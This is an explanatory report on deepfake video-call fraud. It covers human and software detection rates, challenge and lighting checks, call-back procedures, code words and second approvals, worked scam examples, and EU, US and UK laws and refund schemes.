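The test resembled a live call in that Runway generated each clip only once and did not edit the results, but it was very different in most other respects. Gen-4.5 did not have to generate video as fast as it played. Each generated clip also started from a frame of real footage and lasted only five seconds, which gave the picture little time to drift.

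Runway's description of the test doesn't mention sound. On a call, people can notice a voice that doesn't match the lips, or an answer that doesn't fit the question. Nobody in Runway's clips had to respond to the viewer, so the 57.1% doesn't measure how many people a fake would fool in conversation.

### Recorded clips of people talking

People have done better in tests that used clips of someone talking. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared people with detection software at the University of Florida. In the video part, about 1,900 people watched 70 short videos of a person discussing a topic and rated how realistic the face was, according to Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*.

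Participants who judged videos correctly identified them as real or fake about two-thirds of the time, while those who judged still photographs did no better than chance. The University of Florida (2026) said the video group seemed to pick up on small inconsistencies in movement, expression and timing. Movement probably helped, and video calls also show plenty of it.

*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports that participants correctly told real videos from deepfakes in 76% of 780 judgments. They recognised 79% of the real videos and 72% of the deepfakes, but felt equally confident about both. A target who feels sure that a caller is real therefore has little reason to trust that feeling.

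Fully generated talking figures can also be recognisable as fake. *Avatar V* (2026), which introduces a pre-rendered avatar model, reports that raters who saw the model's videos next to real recordings of the same people picked the real one 77.8% of the time. In 61.1% of cases, at least one of three raters chose the fake. Using three raters accounts for much of that figure, because three independent raters who were each wrong 22% of the time would make at least one mistake in about 53% of cases. The test was easier than a scam call, where the victim has no genuine recording to compare with the fake.

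These percentages can't be ranked because they depend heavily on which fakes the researchers chose. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues list earlier video studies with average accuracies from 58% to 89%. In another study, accuracy dropped from 71% on easy deepfakes to 25% on very difficult ones.

More time to look may not help much either. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) took brain and eye measurements from participants as they watched silent videos with no time limit. Neither the participants' judgments nor these measurements identified the deepfakes.

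A bigger difference between the laboratory and a scam is that laboratory participants usually know some of the videos are fake. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* describes a 2024 study in which people answered questions about how likeable a video was before learning that it might be a deepfake. Their accuracy was 51%.

Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, describes a British experiment with a similar result. People who had watched only real videos were almost as likely to report something unusual as people whose set included a deepfake. When the researchers asked participants to pick the fake from five videos, 21.6% succeeded, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. A scam victim starts out with no warning, as some of the participants did.

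Warning people about deepfakes may also make them doubt what is real. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a study of 1,768 people listening to voice recordings, participants were worse at recognising genuine speech than at spotting most kinds of fake. Someone who doubts real voices might hang up on a relative who needs help.

### People on live calls

Researchers seem to have published almost nothing on how often people notice a live fake during a real conversation. A good experiment would put people on video calls without telling them that some callers were using face swaps or generated avatars, then ask what they noticed. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this.

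The closest experiment to a live deepfake call is *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction*, in which researchers built a video-call platform for speed dates and altered participants' smiles as they talked. Participants were unaware of the changes, but were more attracted to each other when the software made their smiles match. This result suggests that people can miss a live alteration when they aren't looking for one. But the participants still had their own faces, and an entirely false face gives people more to notice.

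Companies have already assembled many parts of a better experiment. In Tavus' *Avatar Arena* (2026), people recruited online had two unscripted video calls of about 90 seconds, each with a different company's avatar, then said which they preferred and which seemed more human. Because every call was with an avatar, the study could not measure how often people mistake one for a person. Adding some calls with humans would be a fairly simple change.

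A caller's words may not reveal that it is an AI. According to UC San Diego, people in live text chats judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a suitable persona. An avatar on a video call also has to get the voice, face and timing right, and Runway Characters' two-second pause before each answer is still a clue.

HCAMag's *She beat 261 applicants for the job. She wasn't real* describes how Moore, a security adviser, invented a job applicant called Jackie Morris and used software to change his face and voice live. Morris was one of four applicants out of 262 invited to interview, passed a chatbot screening and went on to a live video interview. During that interview, another program listened to the questions and suggested answers.

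Moore's experiment shows that a live fake can get through a real interview, but one success doesn't show how often that would happen. The interviewers also had no memory of Morris to compare the face with. People who know the supposed caller may not be much safer. *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, based on interviews with victims of deepfake fraud, found that the victims relied on familiar voices and social context instead of checking. They were more likely to believe impersonations of people they knew moderately well, and less likely to verify them.

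### What detection software looks for

Detection software mostly works in one of two ways. Many programs examine individual frames for patterns that AI models tend to leave, such as odd textures or a visible seam around a swapped face. They learn these patterns from large collections of real and fake pictures. Other programs look for signs of a living person, including blinking, eye movements, lips that match the speech, and tiny changes in the face caused by the heartbeat.

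In principle, either kind can examine a live call. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* describes a program that tracks where each person is looking during a two-person video call. It was 82.5% accurate against two real-time deepfake methods. Its developers warned that glare or something blocking the eyes could interfere with it. It might also flag real people who have a squint or whose social differences affect where they look.

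Fakes are harder to detect on calls, partly because video apps compress the picture to save bandwidth, which removes fine detail that a detector may depend on. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues note that programs looking for biological signs need high-quality, high-resolution video. They also need time. At 60 heartbeats a minute, five seconds of video contains only five beats, and the caller may be moving and talking throughout.

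New video models are probably a bigger problem. A detector learns the flaws of the models it has seen, and a new model may have different ones. Vahdati, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) developed a training method in *Seeing the Unseen* because detectors often struggle with video from unfamiliar generators. *SynthForensics* (2026) tested leading detectors on videos of people generated entirely by five text-to-video models and also found failures. Training on the new videos helped, but developers need examples first.

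A detection program's accuracy on new material can be far below its published accuracy. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite earlier programs of the first kind that identified video deepfakes with 80% to 90% accuracy. In the Florida study, the programs performed at chance on videos that people judged correctly two-thirds of the time, even though one of the programs had been about 97% accurate on still photographs.

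### Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector

Nvidia also offers software for detecting AI video, called Synthetic Video Detector. The company announced it at the SIGGRAPH graphics conference on 20 July 2026, although a version had been available since April. The program scores each frame from 0 (real) to 1 (synthetic). It can process high-definition video in as little as 22 milliseconds, presumably per frame, so it should be fast enough to use during a call.

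NVIDIA reported 92% accuracy on uncompressed video, 87% at 15% compression and 82% at 50% compression. Accuracy held up fairly well, but the error rate still more than doubled, from 8% to 18%.

Nvidia's technical description, *synthetic-video-detector* (2026), reports 85.64% accuracy on a separate set of 4,000 videos. The fake training videos came from four text-to-video generators, none of them Runway's. The description mentions neither video calls nor face swaps. A face swap leaves most of the picture real, so a detector trained on completely synthetic scenes may have trouble with it. The detector might do better on generated avatars, but Nvidia has not published a test of that.

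Nvidia built the detector mainly for newsrooms, which receive many clips and have to decide which to examine first. Nvidia says the score is one signal among several and doesn't replace normal checks. The streaming company Wowza is adding the detector to its software so that broadcasters can flag suspicious live video. This use is sensible because an editor who sees a warning can delay the footage and investigate, whereas a person on a call would have to decide what to do while the caller was still talking.

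### Why most alarms would be false

Even a detector much better than Nvidia's would produce mostly false alarms if it checked every video call, because nearly all calls are real. Suppose that one call in 10,000 is fake, and that a detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real calls. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows how common fake calls are. In a million calls, the results would be:

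| | Fake calls | Real calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector raises an alarm | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Detector stays silent | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) would be right, and people would quickly learn to ignore a warning that was wrong so often. For half of its alarms to be right, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in 10,000 genuine calls.

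Nvidia's figures can't be used directly in this calculation because the company did not say how many of the errors were real videos flagged as fake. If the program had the same error rate on real and fake videos, an accuracy of 82% would mean about 2,200 alarms for every fake it caught.

A detector is much more useful on calls that are already suspicious. If a bank checked only calls where someone asked for an urgent transfer to a new account, perhaps one in ten would be fake. Out of 1,000 such calls, the same imaginary detector would catch 95 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag nine real calls, so about 91% of its alarms would be right. But someone would first have to recognise the request as suspicious, and that person could already stop the payment.

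### Asking the caller to do something

In a challenge-response check, the person on the call has to do something that is hard to fake. *DF-Captcha* (2022) set out an early version of the idea, with examples such as turning the head to an unusual angle, pressing on the nose and turning around completely. A real person can easily do these things, but a deepfake model may have been trained on few examples of them.

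*DF-Captcha* argues that the defender has an advantage, because an attacker would need a model that was good at faces and had also learned a huge variety of other actions, while the defender needs to find only one action the model can't handle. A follow-up, *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023), focused on voice calls but included preliminary video trials. The researchers made a realistic live deepfake that ran at 35 frames per second, with negligible distortion as long as the face pointed forwards. They suggested challenges such as folding a shirt, stroking one's hair or picking up an object.

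In *GOTCHA*, Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022) tested the idea on a larger scale. They filmed 47 people doing eight challenges, including moving their heads, covering their faces with a hand, putting on sunglasses and sticking out their tongues. They then swapped the participants' faces using three deepfake systems. A selection of the results was judged by 43 raters who had first practised identifying typical flaws.

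The raters correctly classified 81.2% of the videos. Covering the face with a hand worked best, because the hand often seemed to vanish behind the false face. Two existing detection programs did little better than guessing on the team's videos, probably because they hadn't been trained on flaws like these. A program the team built did much better.

GOTCHA was a weak test of live calls because the participants were filmed first and the fakes were made afterwards, so nobody had to keep a conversation going. Another weakness was that the challenges also made real videos look more suspicious, by about half as much as they did fakes from the most natural-looking of the three deepfake systems.

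Mittal and colleagues also tested an improved face swap. They spent about three weeks training it on a wider range of pictures and added software that separated the face from objects in front of it. It worked well with a hand across the face. After a sequence of four different challenges, however, both the raters and the team's software gave it suspicion scores close to 90%, compared with the raters' cutoff of 37% for calling a video fake.

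A similar approach helps with voices. In *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024), people who listened to callers doing audio challenges were 72.6% accurate alone and 84.5% accurate with help from software.

### A 2026 test on live face swaps

*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful recent test, which used live face swaps. Six volunteers took part in 108 sessions, appearing as themselves in 36 and using one of two face-swapping programs, DeepFaceLive or FaceFusion, in the other 72. In each session, the volunteer sat still for two seconds and then performed five to nine actions in random order. Software checked that the volunteer had done each action while a detector looked for signs of a fake.

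The researchers evaluated the detector by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random fake session a higher suspicion score than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The AUC was 0.878 while volunteers sat still and 0.988 when the researchers averaged the scores from all the actions.

Some of that improvement may have come simply from having more video, since the volunteers sat still for only two seconds. The results for individual types of action were much less clear:

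| What the volunteer did | AUC against DeepFaceLive | AUC against FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sat still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changed expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turned or leaned the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covered part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Did two things at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

With only six volunteers, most of these differences could be due to chance. The clearest result was that covering the face, the trick that worked best in GOTCHA, made FaceFusion's fakes harder to detect than sitting still did. FaceFusion is freely available and has an option that keeps hands and other objects in front of the false face. The researchers had turned this option on but did not repeat the test with it off, so they can't be sure that it caused the result.

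The fakes also took longer to complete an action, with a median of 4.0 seconds for DeepFaceLive and 3.6 seconds for FaceFusion, compared with 3.1 seconds for real people. Covering the face produced the most noticeable delays, so it could still be a clue even when the picture looked good. But the difference is small, and a slow connection could easily hide it or make a real person look suspicious.

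The complete system missed two of the 72 fakes and rejected four of the 36 real sessions. It detected face swaps well, but a bank that turned away one in nine honest customers would soon have to change its procedure. The test conditions were also more controlled than real calls would be. The volunteers sat in diffuse daylight at a set distance from the camera, and Firc and colleagues excluded sessions in which someone ran out of time.

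Outside the laboratory, people have exposed suspected fakes by asking them to raise a hand. Fortune (2025) described a recruiter who noticed that a job candidate's mouth was out of sync and the edges of the face were distorted. She asked the candidate to wave a hand in front of the face, and the candidate immediately left the call. In another interview, the candidate twice ignored a request to hold up a hand, and the interviewer ended the call (Fortune, 2025). Neither candidate raised a hand, so the gesture itself revealed nothing.

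### Changing the light

Another check uses the light from the caller's screen. Gerstner and Farid (2022), in *Detecting Real-Time Deep-Fake Videos Using Active Illumination*, pointed out that people on video calls usually sit in front of a display, which lights their faces. Their method works in three steps:

1. The software makes a controlled change to what the caller's screen displays.
2. The light on a real caller's face changes with it, and the camera records this.
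3. The software compares the change in the video with the change it expected. A mismatch suggests a fake.

This method is less awkward than asking the caller to stick out their tongue, because the caller doesn't have to do anything. *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing* (2022) describes a related method that displays a distinctive pattern and looks for its reflection in the caller's eyes. The video must be sharp enough to show the reflection.

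People find lighting checks hard to judge by eye. Mittal and colleagues included a flashing light in GOTCHA, and it led raters to mistake some real videos for fakes and some fakes for real. The flash also helped their software detect fakes much less than a hand across the face did. A flash is cruder than the controlled lighting change that Gerstner and Farid proposed, so these results don't show that Gerstner and Farid's method fails, but they suggest leaving the measurement to software.

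Even software may struggle if sunlight overpowers the screen's light or a webcam automatically corrects the brightness. Firc and colleagues did not include lighting among their challenges, so their 2026 results don't show how well a lighting challenge works on newer face swaps.

### Would these tricks expose a generated avatar?

A hand passing in front of the face causes trouble for a face swap because the camera captures the hand and the room, while a model generates the face. The software has to work out which parts of the face to hide, and mistakes show up as flicker or a vanishing finger.

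A generated avatar need not show the seam that exposed face swaps, because the model draws the hand along with the face, though it may draw the hand badly.

An avatar that responds only to speech may keep talking when asked to make a movement. The weakest system in GOTCHA, a relative of today's avatars, animated a single picture. It could move the head but failed most other challenges. But Mittal and colleagues left out diffusion models, which at the time could not produce good video fast enough for a call. Runway Characters and Vidu S1 can now produce it fast enough.

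Newer models can also follow directions, as Runway's March demonstration and Vidu S1 showed. If a scammer or a voice agent could relay the target's request quickly enough, the avatar might carry it out. General video models learn from footage of people doing many different things, which weakens the argument in *DF-Captcha* that an attacker would struggle to teach a model so many actions.

Asking a caller to turn their head may remain a better test than asking them to cover their face when the target knows the supposed caller well. A daughter might notice that an avatar of her father has the wrong nose in profile. The test would be much less useful against an invented romantic partner, because the target would have no real profile to compare with the avatar's.

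Lighting checks should in theory work well on generated avatars, because there is no face in front of the screen for the light to fall on. An avatar would pass only if its software detected the change in light and altered the picture to match. None of the challenge and lighting studies described here tested today's generated avatars, so we can only infer how well either kind of check would work from how the models are built.

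For now, a target learns more when a caller fails a challenge than when the caller passes one. If a caller repeatedly refuses to turn their head, the target has good reason to end the call, even though a real person might refuse out of embarrassment. A caller who waves a hand smoothly across their face could be a real person, a FaceFusion user or possibly a generated avatar.

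## Which protections still work when a face on a call proves nothing

An employee who can't tell whether the finance director on a video call is real can still hang up and phone the director. The phone call shows whether the director asked for the money, which matters more than whether the face was genuine. The Association for Financial Professionals, a US body for people who manage companies' money, calls this relying on "procedure, not perception" in *From BEC to Deepfakes, Payments Fraud Is Only Getting More Sophisticated* (2026). The article points out that staff used to spot fraudulent emails by their bad spelling, until language models removed that clue.

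Checking the request, unlike checking the face, doesn't become less reliable as video models improve. A phone call to the real director exposes a recording, a face swap, a generated avatar or a forged email equally well. A company that prepared only for fake faces would miss most of the fraud. In AFP's annual survey of 465 finance staff (AFP, 2026), 70% of organisations that had experienced attempted or successful payment fraud named email as a source, while 7% named a deepfake attempt.

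But these procedures depend on things that criminals can also attack, such as a phone number, a shared secret or a colleague's independence.

### Call-back checks

In a call-back check, the person who receives a request confirms it through a number or channel they already had. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) recommends finding a number for the supposed caller independently and calling it. Calling back matters because criminals can fake the number shown on an incoming call. In a case from AFP's *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* (2026), a fraudster posing as a company's bank appeared to call from the bank's real number. The company discovered the fraud by contacting the bank separately.

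A call-back check fails if the criminal supplied the number. O'Conner (2022), in *Call your customers ... not the fraudster!*, described a criminal who broke into the email of a bank's large corporate customer and introduced himself to the bank as the company's new finance chief. He said the company was changing its phone system and gave a new number, then waited several weeks before asking for a transfer. By then his number was in the bank's records, so a call-back to it would have reached him.

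A respondent to AFP's survey described a simpler mistake. Staff received an email with new bank details from a supposed client and confirmed them by calling the number in that email. The company lost nothing, but only by luck. Its system failed to save the change, so the first payment went to the real client. Staff then wired money to the fraudster, but it came back because the fraudster's account couldn't accept wires.

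According to AFP, one company began requiring new suppliers to confirm their bank details on a recorded video call after it received a deepfaked payment request over Slack, a workplace messaging service. This is a poor defence against live fakes, because a scammer can use an avatar on that call too. The recording might help investigators afterwards.

Finance staff rate call-backs highly. In AFP's survey, 94% of organisations said they confirmed transfers by calling an authorised contact on a number from official records. Of the respondents, 63% rated this very effective and 31% effective, the best result of the eight measures. These are opinions from people who run the checks, and few organisations go without call-backs to provide a comparison. No controlled trial seems to have measured how much money call-backs save.

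### Code words

A code word is a secret that people agree on before they need it. If a caller who appears to be a man's daughter says she is at a police station and needs bail money, he asks for the word. However well the software copies his daughter's face and voice, it can't produce a word she has never written online or said to a stranger.

Hany Farid, who helped develop the screen-lighting check, uses a safe word with his wife. In Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*, he calls the idea simple and hard to defeat, as long as people remember to ask for the word. He suggests that couples quiz each other occasionally, because they will rarely use the word and may forget it. The digital rights group EFF recommends writing it down at home, since people forget basic things in a panic and a scammer is unlikely to break in to find it.

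*Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) reports that many of its older participants in the north-eastern United States had already agreed code words with relatives. Others planned to ask something only the family would know, and one had used such a question during a recent scam attempt. The participants considered shared knowledge a strong protection, but the researchers didn't test it. A family question is probably weaker than a code word, because a criminal who has broken into someone's messages may find the answer there.

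A scammer can also get around a family code word. The fake daughter may say she has hit her head and can't remember it, or ask her father to say it first to prove who he is. Once he says it, the word is useless. Some families would also struggle to refuse a crying relative who has forgotten the word, so they need to agree in advance to hang up and call back.

Fewer companies use secrets like this. AFP found that 42% of organisations had passcodes known only to the two parties in a transfer, and 52% of respondents rated the method very effective.

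Phones could store a shared secret so that people don't have to remember one. *CallShield* (2026) describes software for voice calls in which two people, or a customer and a bank, save a secret key on their devices beforehand. During a call, the caller's device uses the key to calculate a short authentication code and sends it through the audio channel, and the receiving device checks the code with its own copy of the key. Nobody says the secret aloud, so a scammer can't coax it out of anyone during the call. But the code only proves that the calling device holds the key, so a thief with an unlocked phone could pass the test. The method also doesn't work between strangers, because they have no shared key.

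### A second approver and a delay

Companies can also require two people to approve a payment. The Federal Reserve's *Payments Security* recommends a second review of payment requests and changes before anyone processes them. This protects the company if one person is fooled, but only if the second person checks the request separately.

Suppose a convincing fake fools one employee in five. If two employees check independently, it fools both one time in 25. But if they attend the same video meeting and hear the same story, they may well make the same mistake, and the second approval then adds little protection.

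In AFP's survey, 94% of organisations required senior approval for transactions above a certain size. This rule can fail in a fake-executive fraud because the employee thinks a senior manager has already approved the payment. A criminal can also avoid the rule by asking for several smaller sums, which is one reason to apply the limit to the day's total.

A delay gives people time to do the other checks and takes away the urgency that scammers rely on. If those checks uncover a scam, the money is still in the account and doesn't have to be recovered. AFP advises companies to set standard turnaround times and look closely at any request for faster payment.

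Time matters because much of the money sent to scammers can be gone before anyone tries to stop it. In 2025 the FBI handled 3,574 reports of fraudulent transfers within the United States, worth $833 million, and got $507 million (61%) frozen. British payment firms recovered only 16% of the value of scams eligible for a refund in the first year of the country's reimbursement scheme, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The two figures measure different things, and the FBI's cases probably include many that victims reported quickly.

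There is little evidence on the effect of delays alone. One firm told Frontier Economics that it had introduced holds on riskier payments, along with new detection models, clearer warnings and customer education. Its losses were about 50% lower than it had forecast. This doesn't show how much the holds contributed, and the forecast may have been too high.

### A worked example: the urgent transfer

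An employee in a company's accounts department joins a video call with the finance director, who is supposedly travelling. The director is a generated avatar. It asks for $400,000 to be in a new account by the afternoon, for a deal that the employee must not discuss with anyone. The protections would act in this order:

1. **Before the call.** The company has a rule that nobody can order a payment by email, message or video call. The request is therefore invalid even if the director is real. In one of AFP's cases, a fake finance chief on a video call asked for an urgent payment via WhatsApp, and a "stop, think and ask" policy requiring further validation prevented it.
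2. **During the call.** The employee asks for the passcode. The scammer doesn't have it, so the avatar gets angry or claims to have forgotten. The employee needs to know that the company will support a refusal, even if the director turns out to be real.
3. **After the call.** The employee rings the director on the number in the staff directory and learns that there is no deal. The Arup employee made this check only after sending the money.
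4. **When entering the payment.** The software won't release the money until a colleague who wasn't on the call approves it. That colleague makes a separate check. The demand for secrecy is an attempt to prevent this, as was the non-disclosure agreement in the Singapore case.
5. **At the bank.** The account is new and the amount is unusual, so the bank holds the payment and contacts the company. It may also compare the name the employee entered with the name on the receiving account.
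6. **After the payment.** If everything else has failed, the employee reports the transfer immediately and the bank tries to freeze it.

The passcode and the call-back depend on an employee remembering them while a superior is demanding money. The second approval can work even if the employee is convinced the call is real, because the software enforces it. A company that has to prioritize should probably start with the second approval and make sure that the second person always calls back.

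### The same call in a romance scam

Now suppose the avatar appears as a woman the victim met on a dating app two months ago. She is affectionate on video and wants him to put $40,000 into a cryptocurrency investment.

Calling back doesn't protect a man whose online contact is a scammer, because the only number he has is the one she gave him, and the scammer will answer it. A code word would only prove that he was talking to the same scammer as before. A video call is no safeguard either, since the FBI warned in July 2026 that scammers make AI videos to "prove" that an online contact is a real person.

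The most useful check is on what the caller asks for. The FBI advises people not to send money, gift cards or cryptocurrency to anyone they have met only online or by phone. People can follow this rule without deciding whether the face on a call is real, and it also covers real people, who may be scammers too. Meeting in person would rule out an avatar, but an investment the person recommends could still be fraudulent.

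This rule is hard for a victim to apply to someone he thinks he loves. Nobody else has to approve the payment, unless he has arranged for a relative to do so. A one-day delay may achieve little when the scam has already lasted two months, and the scammer can tell him what to say if the bank asks questions.

The remaining protection is an outsider who contacts the victim. Bank staff told Frontier Economics that specialist teams sometimes have to speak to customers directly to "break the spell". In the United States, the FBI's Operation Level Up looks for people caught in cryptocurrency investment scams and warns them. It reduced potential losses by more than $500 million, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary of the FBI's annual report. That figure depends on an estimate of what people would have lost without a warning, so it's less certain than a count of money frozen. It is still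 the best sign that an outsider can interrupt this kind of scam after the victim trusts the face on the call.

### Laws that bind honest companies

Article 50 of the EU AI Act is the main European law on disclosing AI to the people who see it or talk to it. An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed many of the Act's other rules. That amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*. It left most of Article 50's timetable alone, and by 5 December 2026 all of these duties applied:

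| Duty | Who has to do it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | The system's provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic content so that software can recognise it | The system's provider | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| Disclose that a deepfake is artificial | The organisation using the system | 2 August 2026 |

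Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) and Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* both give these start dates. The European Commission adopted guidelines on the duties on 20 July, and a voluntary code of practice covers marking. Content in circulation before 2 August doesn't need a mark. ComplianceHub.Wiki puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

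For Runway's customers in the EU, these rules are stricter than the company's own policy, which requires disclosure only "in some contexts". Runway's sample persona, Lydia Marin, would need some clear sign that she is an AI. Runway Characters was on sale before August, so the company had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule.

None of this would stop the avatar in the worked example. A criminal won't announce that the finance director is fake, and a machine-readable mark would probably not reach the employee. Under the law, avatars used honestly should identify themselves. People may come to expect this, but a caller who doesn't mention being an AI could still be one.

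In *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, Jakimenko (2026) argues that the Act's lack of rules on identity verification is a serious omission. She founded a deepfake-detection company and so would gain from such rules, but she is right that labelling content is a separate problem from proving who a customer is.

US law focuses on the impersonation. Federal wire fraud law makes it a crime to obtain money by deception over the phone or internet, with or without AI. Since April 2024, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has also banned impersonating businesses and government bodies, which lets the agency seek refunds and penalties in court. In February 2024, the FTC proposed extending that rule to the impersonation of individuals. The proposal would also cover companies that know, or have reason to know, that customers will use their tools for illegal impersonation,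 which could affect the makers of face-swapping software marketed to scammers.

State laws give people rights over their own likenesses. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice as well as their name and image. It also allows lawsuits against those who distribute tools whose main purpose is to copy these without permission. A finance director could use a law like this against someone who cloned their voice, but the company that lost $400,000 would usually have to rely on other laws. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes platforms remove intimate images, including deepfakes, posted without the subject's consent, but it doesn't cover fraudulent business calls.

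These laws can punish criminals whom the authorities can identify and reach, and they can put pressure on companies with offices and assets. They offer little protection against an unknown gang running its own software in another country.

### Laws that make banks prevent or repay fraud

Legal duties on banks can protect people even when criminals ignore the law, because stolen money usually has to pass through an account. In Britain, payment firms have had to refund most consumers tricked into making a bank transfer since October 2024, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's firm and the firm that received the money each pay half. This gives the receiving firm a reason to look for "mule" accounts, which criminals use to collect and move stolen money.

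The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026), which introduced the scheme, reports that victims got back £316 million in the first 18 months, 88% of the money lost in eligible claims. Frontier Economics gives a lower rate, 65%, because it also counts losses that the scheme doesn't cover. By that measure, the rate was 54% before the scheme.

Fraud also fell. Frontier Economics, which the PSR hired to evaluate the scheme, estimated that the value of these scams was about 21% lower in the first year than in 2023, a drop of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 40,000 a month to 35,000. The five firms that had received the most fraud, relative to their size, cut their rates by between 52% and 94%. None of the five that had received the least cut theirs by more than 23%.

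Frontier Economics treats this pattern as evidence that the refunds caused much of the fall, since the worst firms had the most to lose. That is plausible, and firms said the same in interviews. But unusually bad figures often improve anyway, and the rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. The evaluation also relied on scams that victims reported within six months, so it can't show whether the scheme reduced long-running romance and investment scams, which victims often take much longer to recognise.

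The scheme would do little for either victim in the worked examples. It covers only individuals, very small businesses and small charities, so a company like Arup would get nothing. It also excludes international payments and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, like the ones the romance victim was making. Victims must report eligible payments to the firm within 13 months, but one claims company found that investment scams took 18 months on average to report.

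US victims have less protection. Thoelcke (2026) explains in *Banks Say You Authorized It* that federal rules cover money stolen from a consumer's account, but generally not money a scammer persuades the consumer to send. Wire transfers by companies mostly fall under state commercial law, and a company usually bears the loss if its own authorised employee ordered the payment.

A lawsuit against PNC Bank may test whether a bank has to step in when a customer is being scammed. *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?* (Place, 2026) describes Jeffrey Maas, a 76-year-old PNC customer who lost $390,000 in a scam involving gold coins and a fake antivirus bill. PNC says it had no obligation to step in. A state judge has let the case go ahead, but Maas could still lose.

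Nacha, which sets the rules for the US ACH bank-transfer network, introduced fraud monitoring requirements for larger participants in March 2026 and for the rest in June. The requirements cover both the institutions that send payments and those that receive them, according to AFP, but they don't promise victims a refund.

Scammers often deceive people through dating apps, social networks and video-call services before any bank sees a payment. The companies that run these services pay nothing towards refunds under the British scheme, and Frontier Economics heard concerns that this will weaken the scheme in the long run. Australia passed a law in 2025 that allows the government to impose scam-prevention duties on digital platforms and phone companies as well as banks.

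### Cost, delay and blame

Critics in the payments industry call the British scheme an "expensive refund mechanism" that pays for scams without stopping them, according to Payment Expert's *UK’s APP fraud rules branded an ‘expensive refund mechanism’* (2026). The fall in fraud is good evidence against that criticism. Total refunds stayed about the same because firms refunded a larger share of a smaller amount of fraud losses.

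The scheme created other costs, which Frontier Economics put at £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for detecting and preventing fraud. After these costs, the £73 million drop leaves a benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The financial case is reasonable but not secure, because scams involving international payments grew by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025. If the scheme had pushed all of that fraud there, the real reduction would be only £34 million, less than the scheme cost. Frontier Economics thinks its estimate is cautious because fraud would probably have grown without the scheme. The estimate also leaves out the distress that victims avoided.

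Checks also delay legitimate payments. A supplier may wait an extra day for its money, and a home buyer could miss a deadline. Frontier Economics found more friction in Britain, mainly for riskier payments such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges, but no clear sign that people were using bank transfers less. Companies can reduce delays by checking new accounts and changed bank details most carefully and letting routine payments to known suppliers go through.

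Refunds could make people careless. The PSR sees no sign of this, and firms have rejected only 3% of claims because the customer didn't take enough care. But in a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew the scheme existed. Refunds can't make people careless if they don't know about them, so the risk may grow as more people learn about the scheme.

Firms also vary widely around the 3% average. One rejected more than a quarter of claims for lack of caution, while others never used that reason. A victim's chance of a refund can therefore depend on what the firm thinks a sensible person would have noticed, and live fakes will make that harder to judge.

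Companies can blame their staff in a similar way. In AFP's survey, 84% of organisations retrained or reprimanded employees who repeatedly failed tests with simulated scam emails, and 35% dismissed them. Respondents rated dismissal the least effective of the eight measures. Employees who fear for their jobs may also delay admitting a mistake, though the bank has the best chance of freezing the money if they report it immediately.

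Insurers now want evidence that companies document their call-back procedures, train staff and test them, according to PLUS (2026), an association for liability insurers. This could make companies follow the procedures more reliably, but it could also give an insurer grounds to dispute a claim when one frightened employee skipped a step. PLUS recommends encouraging staff to pause and raise suspicions, even if they turn out to be wrong. For that to work, real finance directors have to accept that staff may hang up on them and call back.
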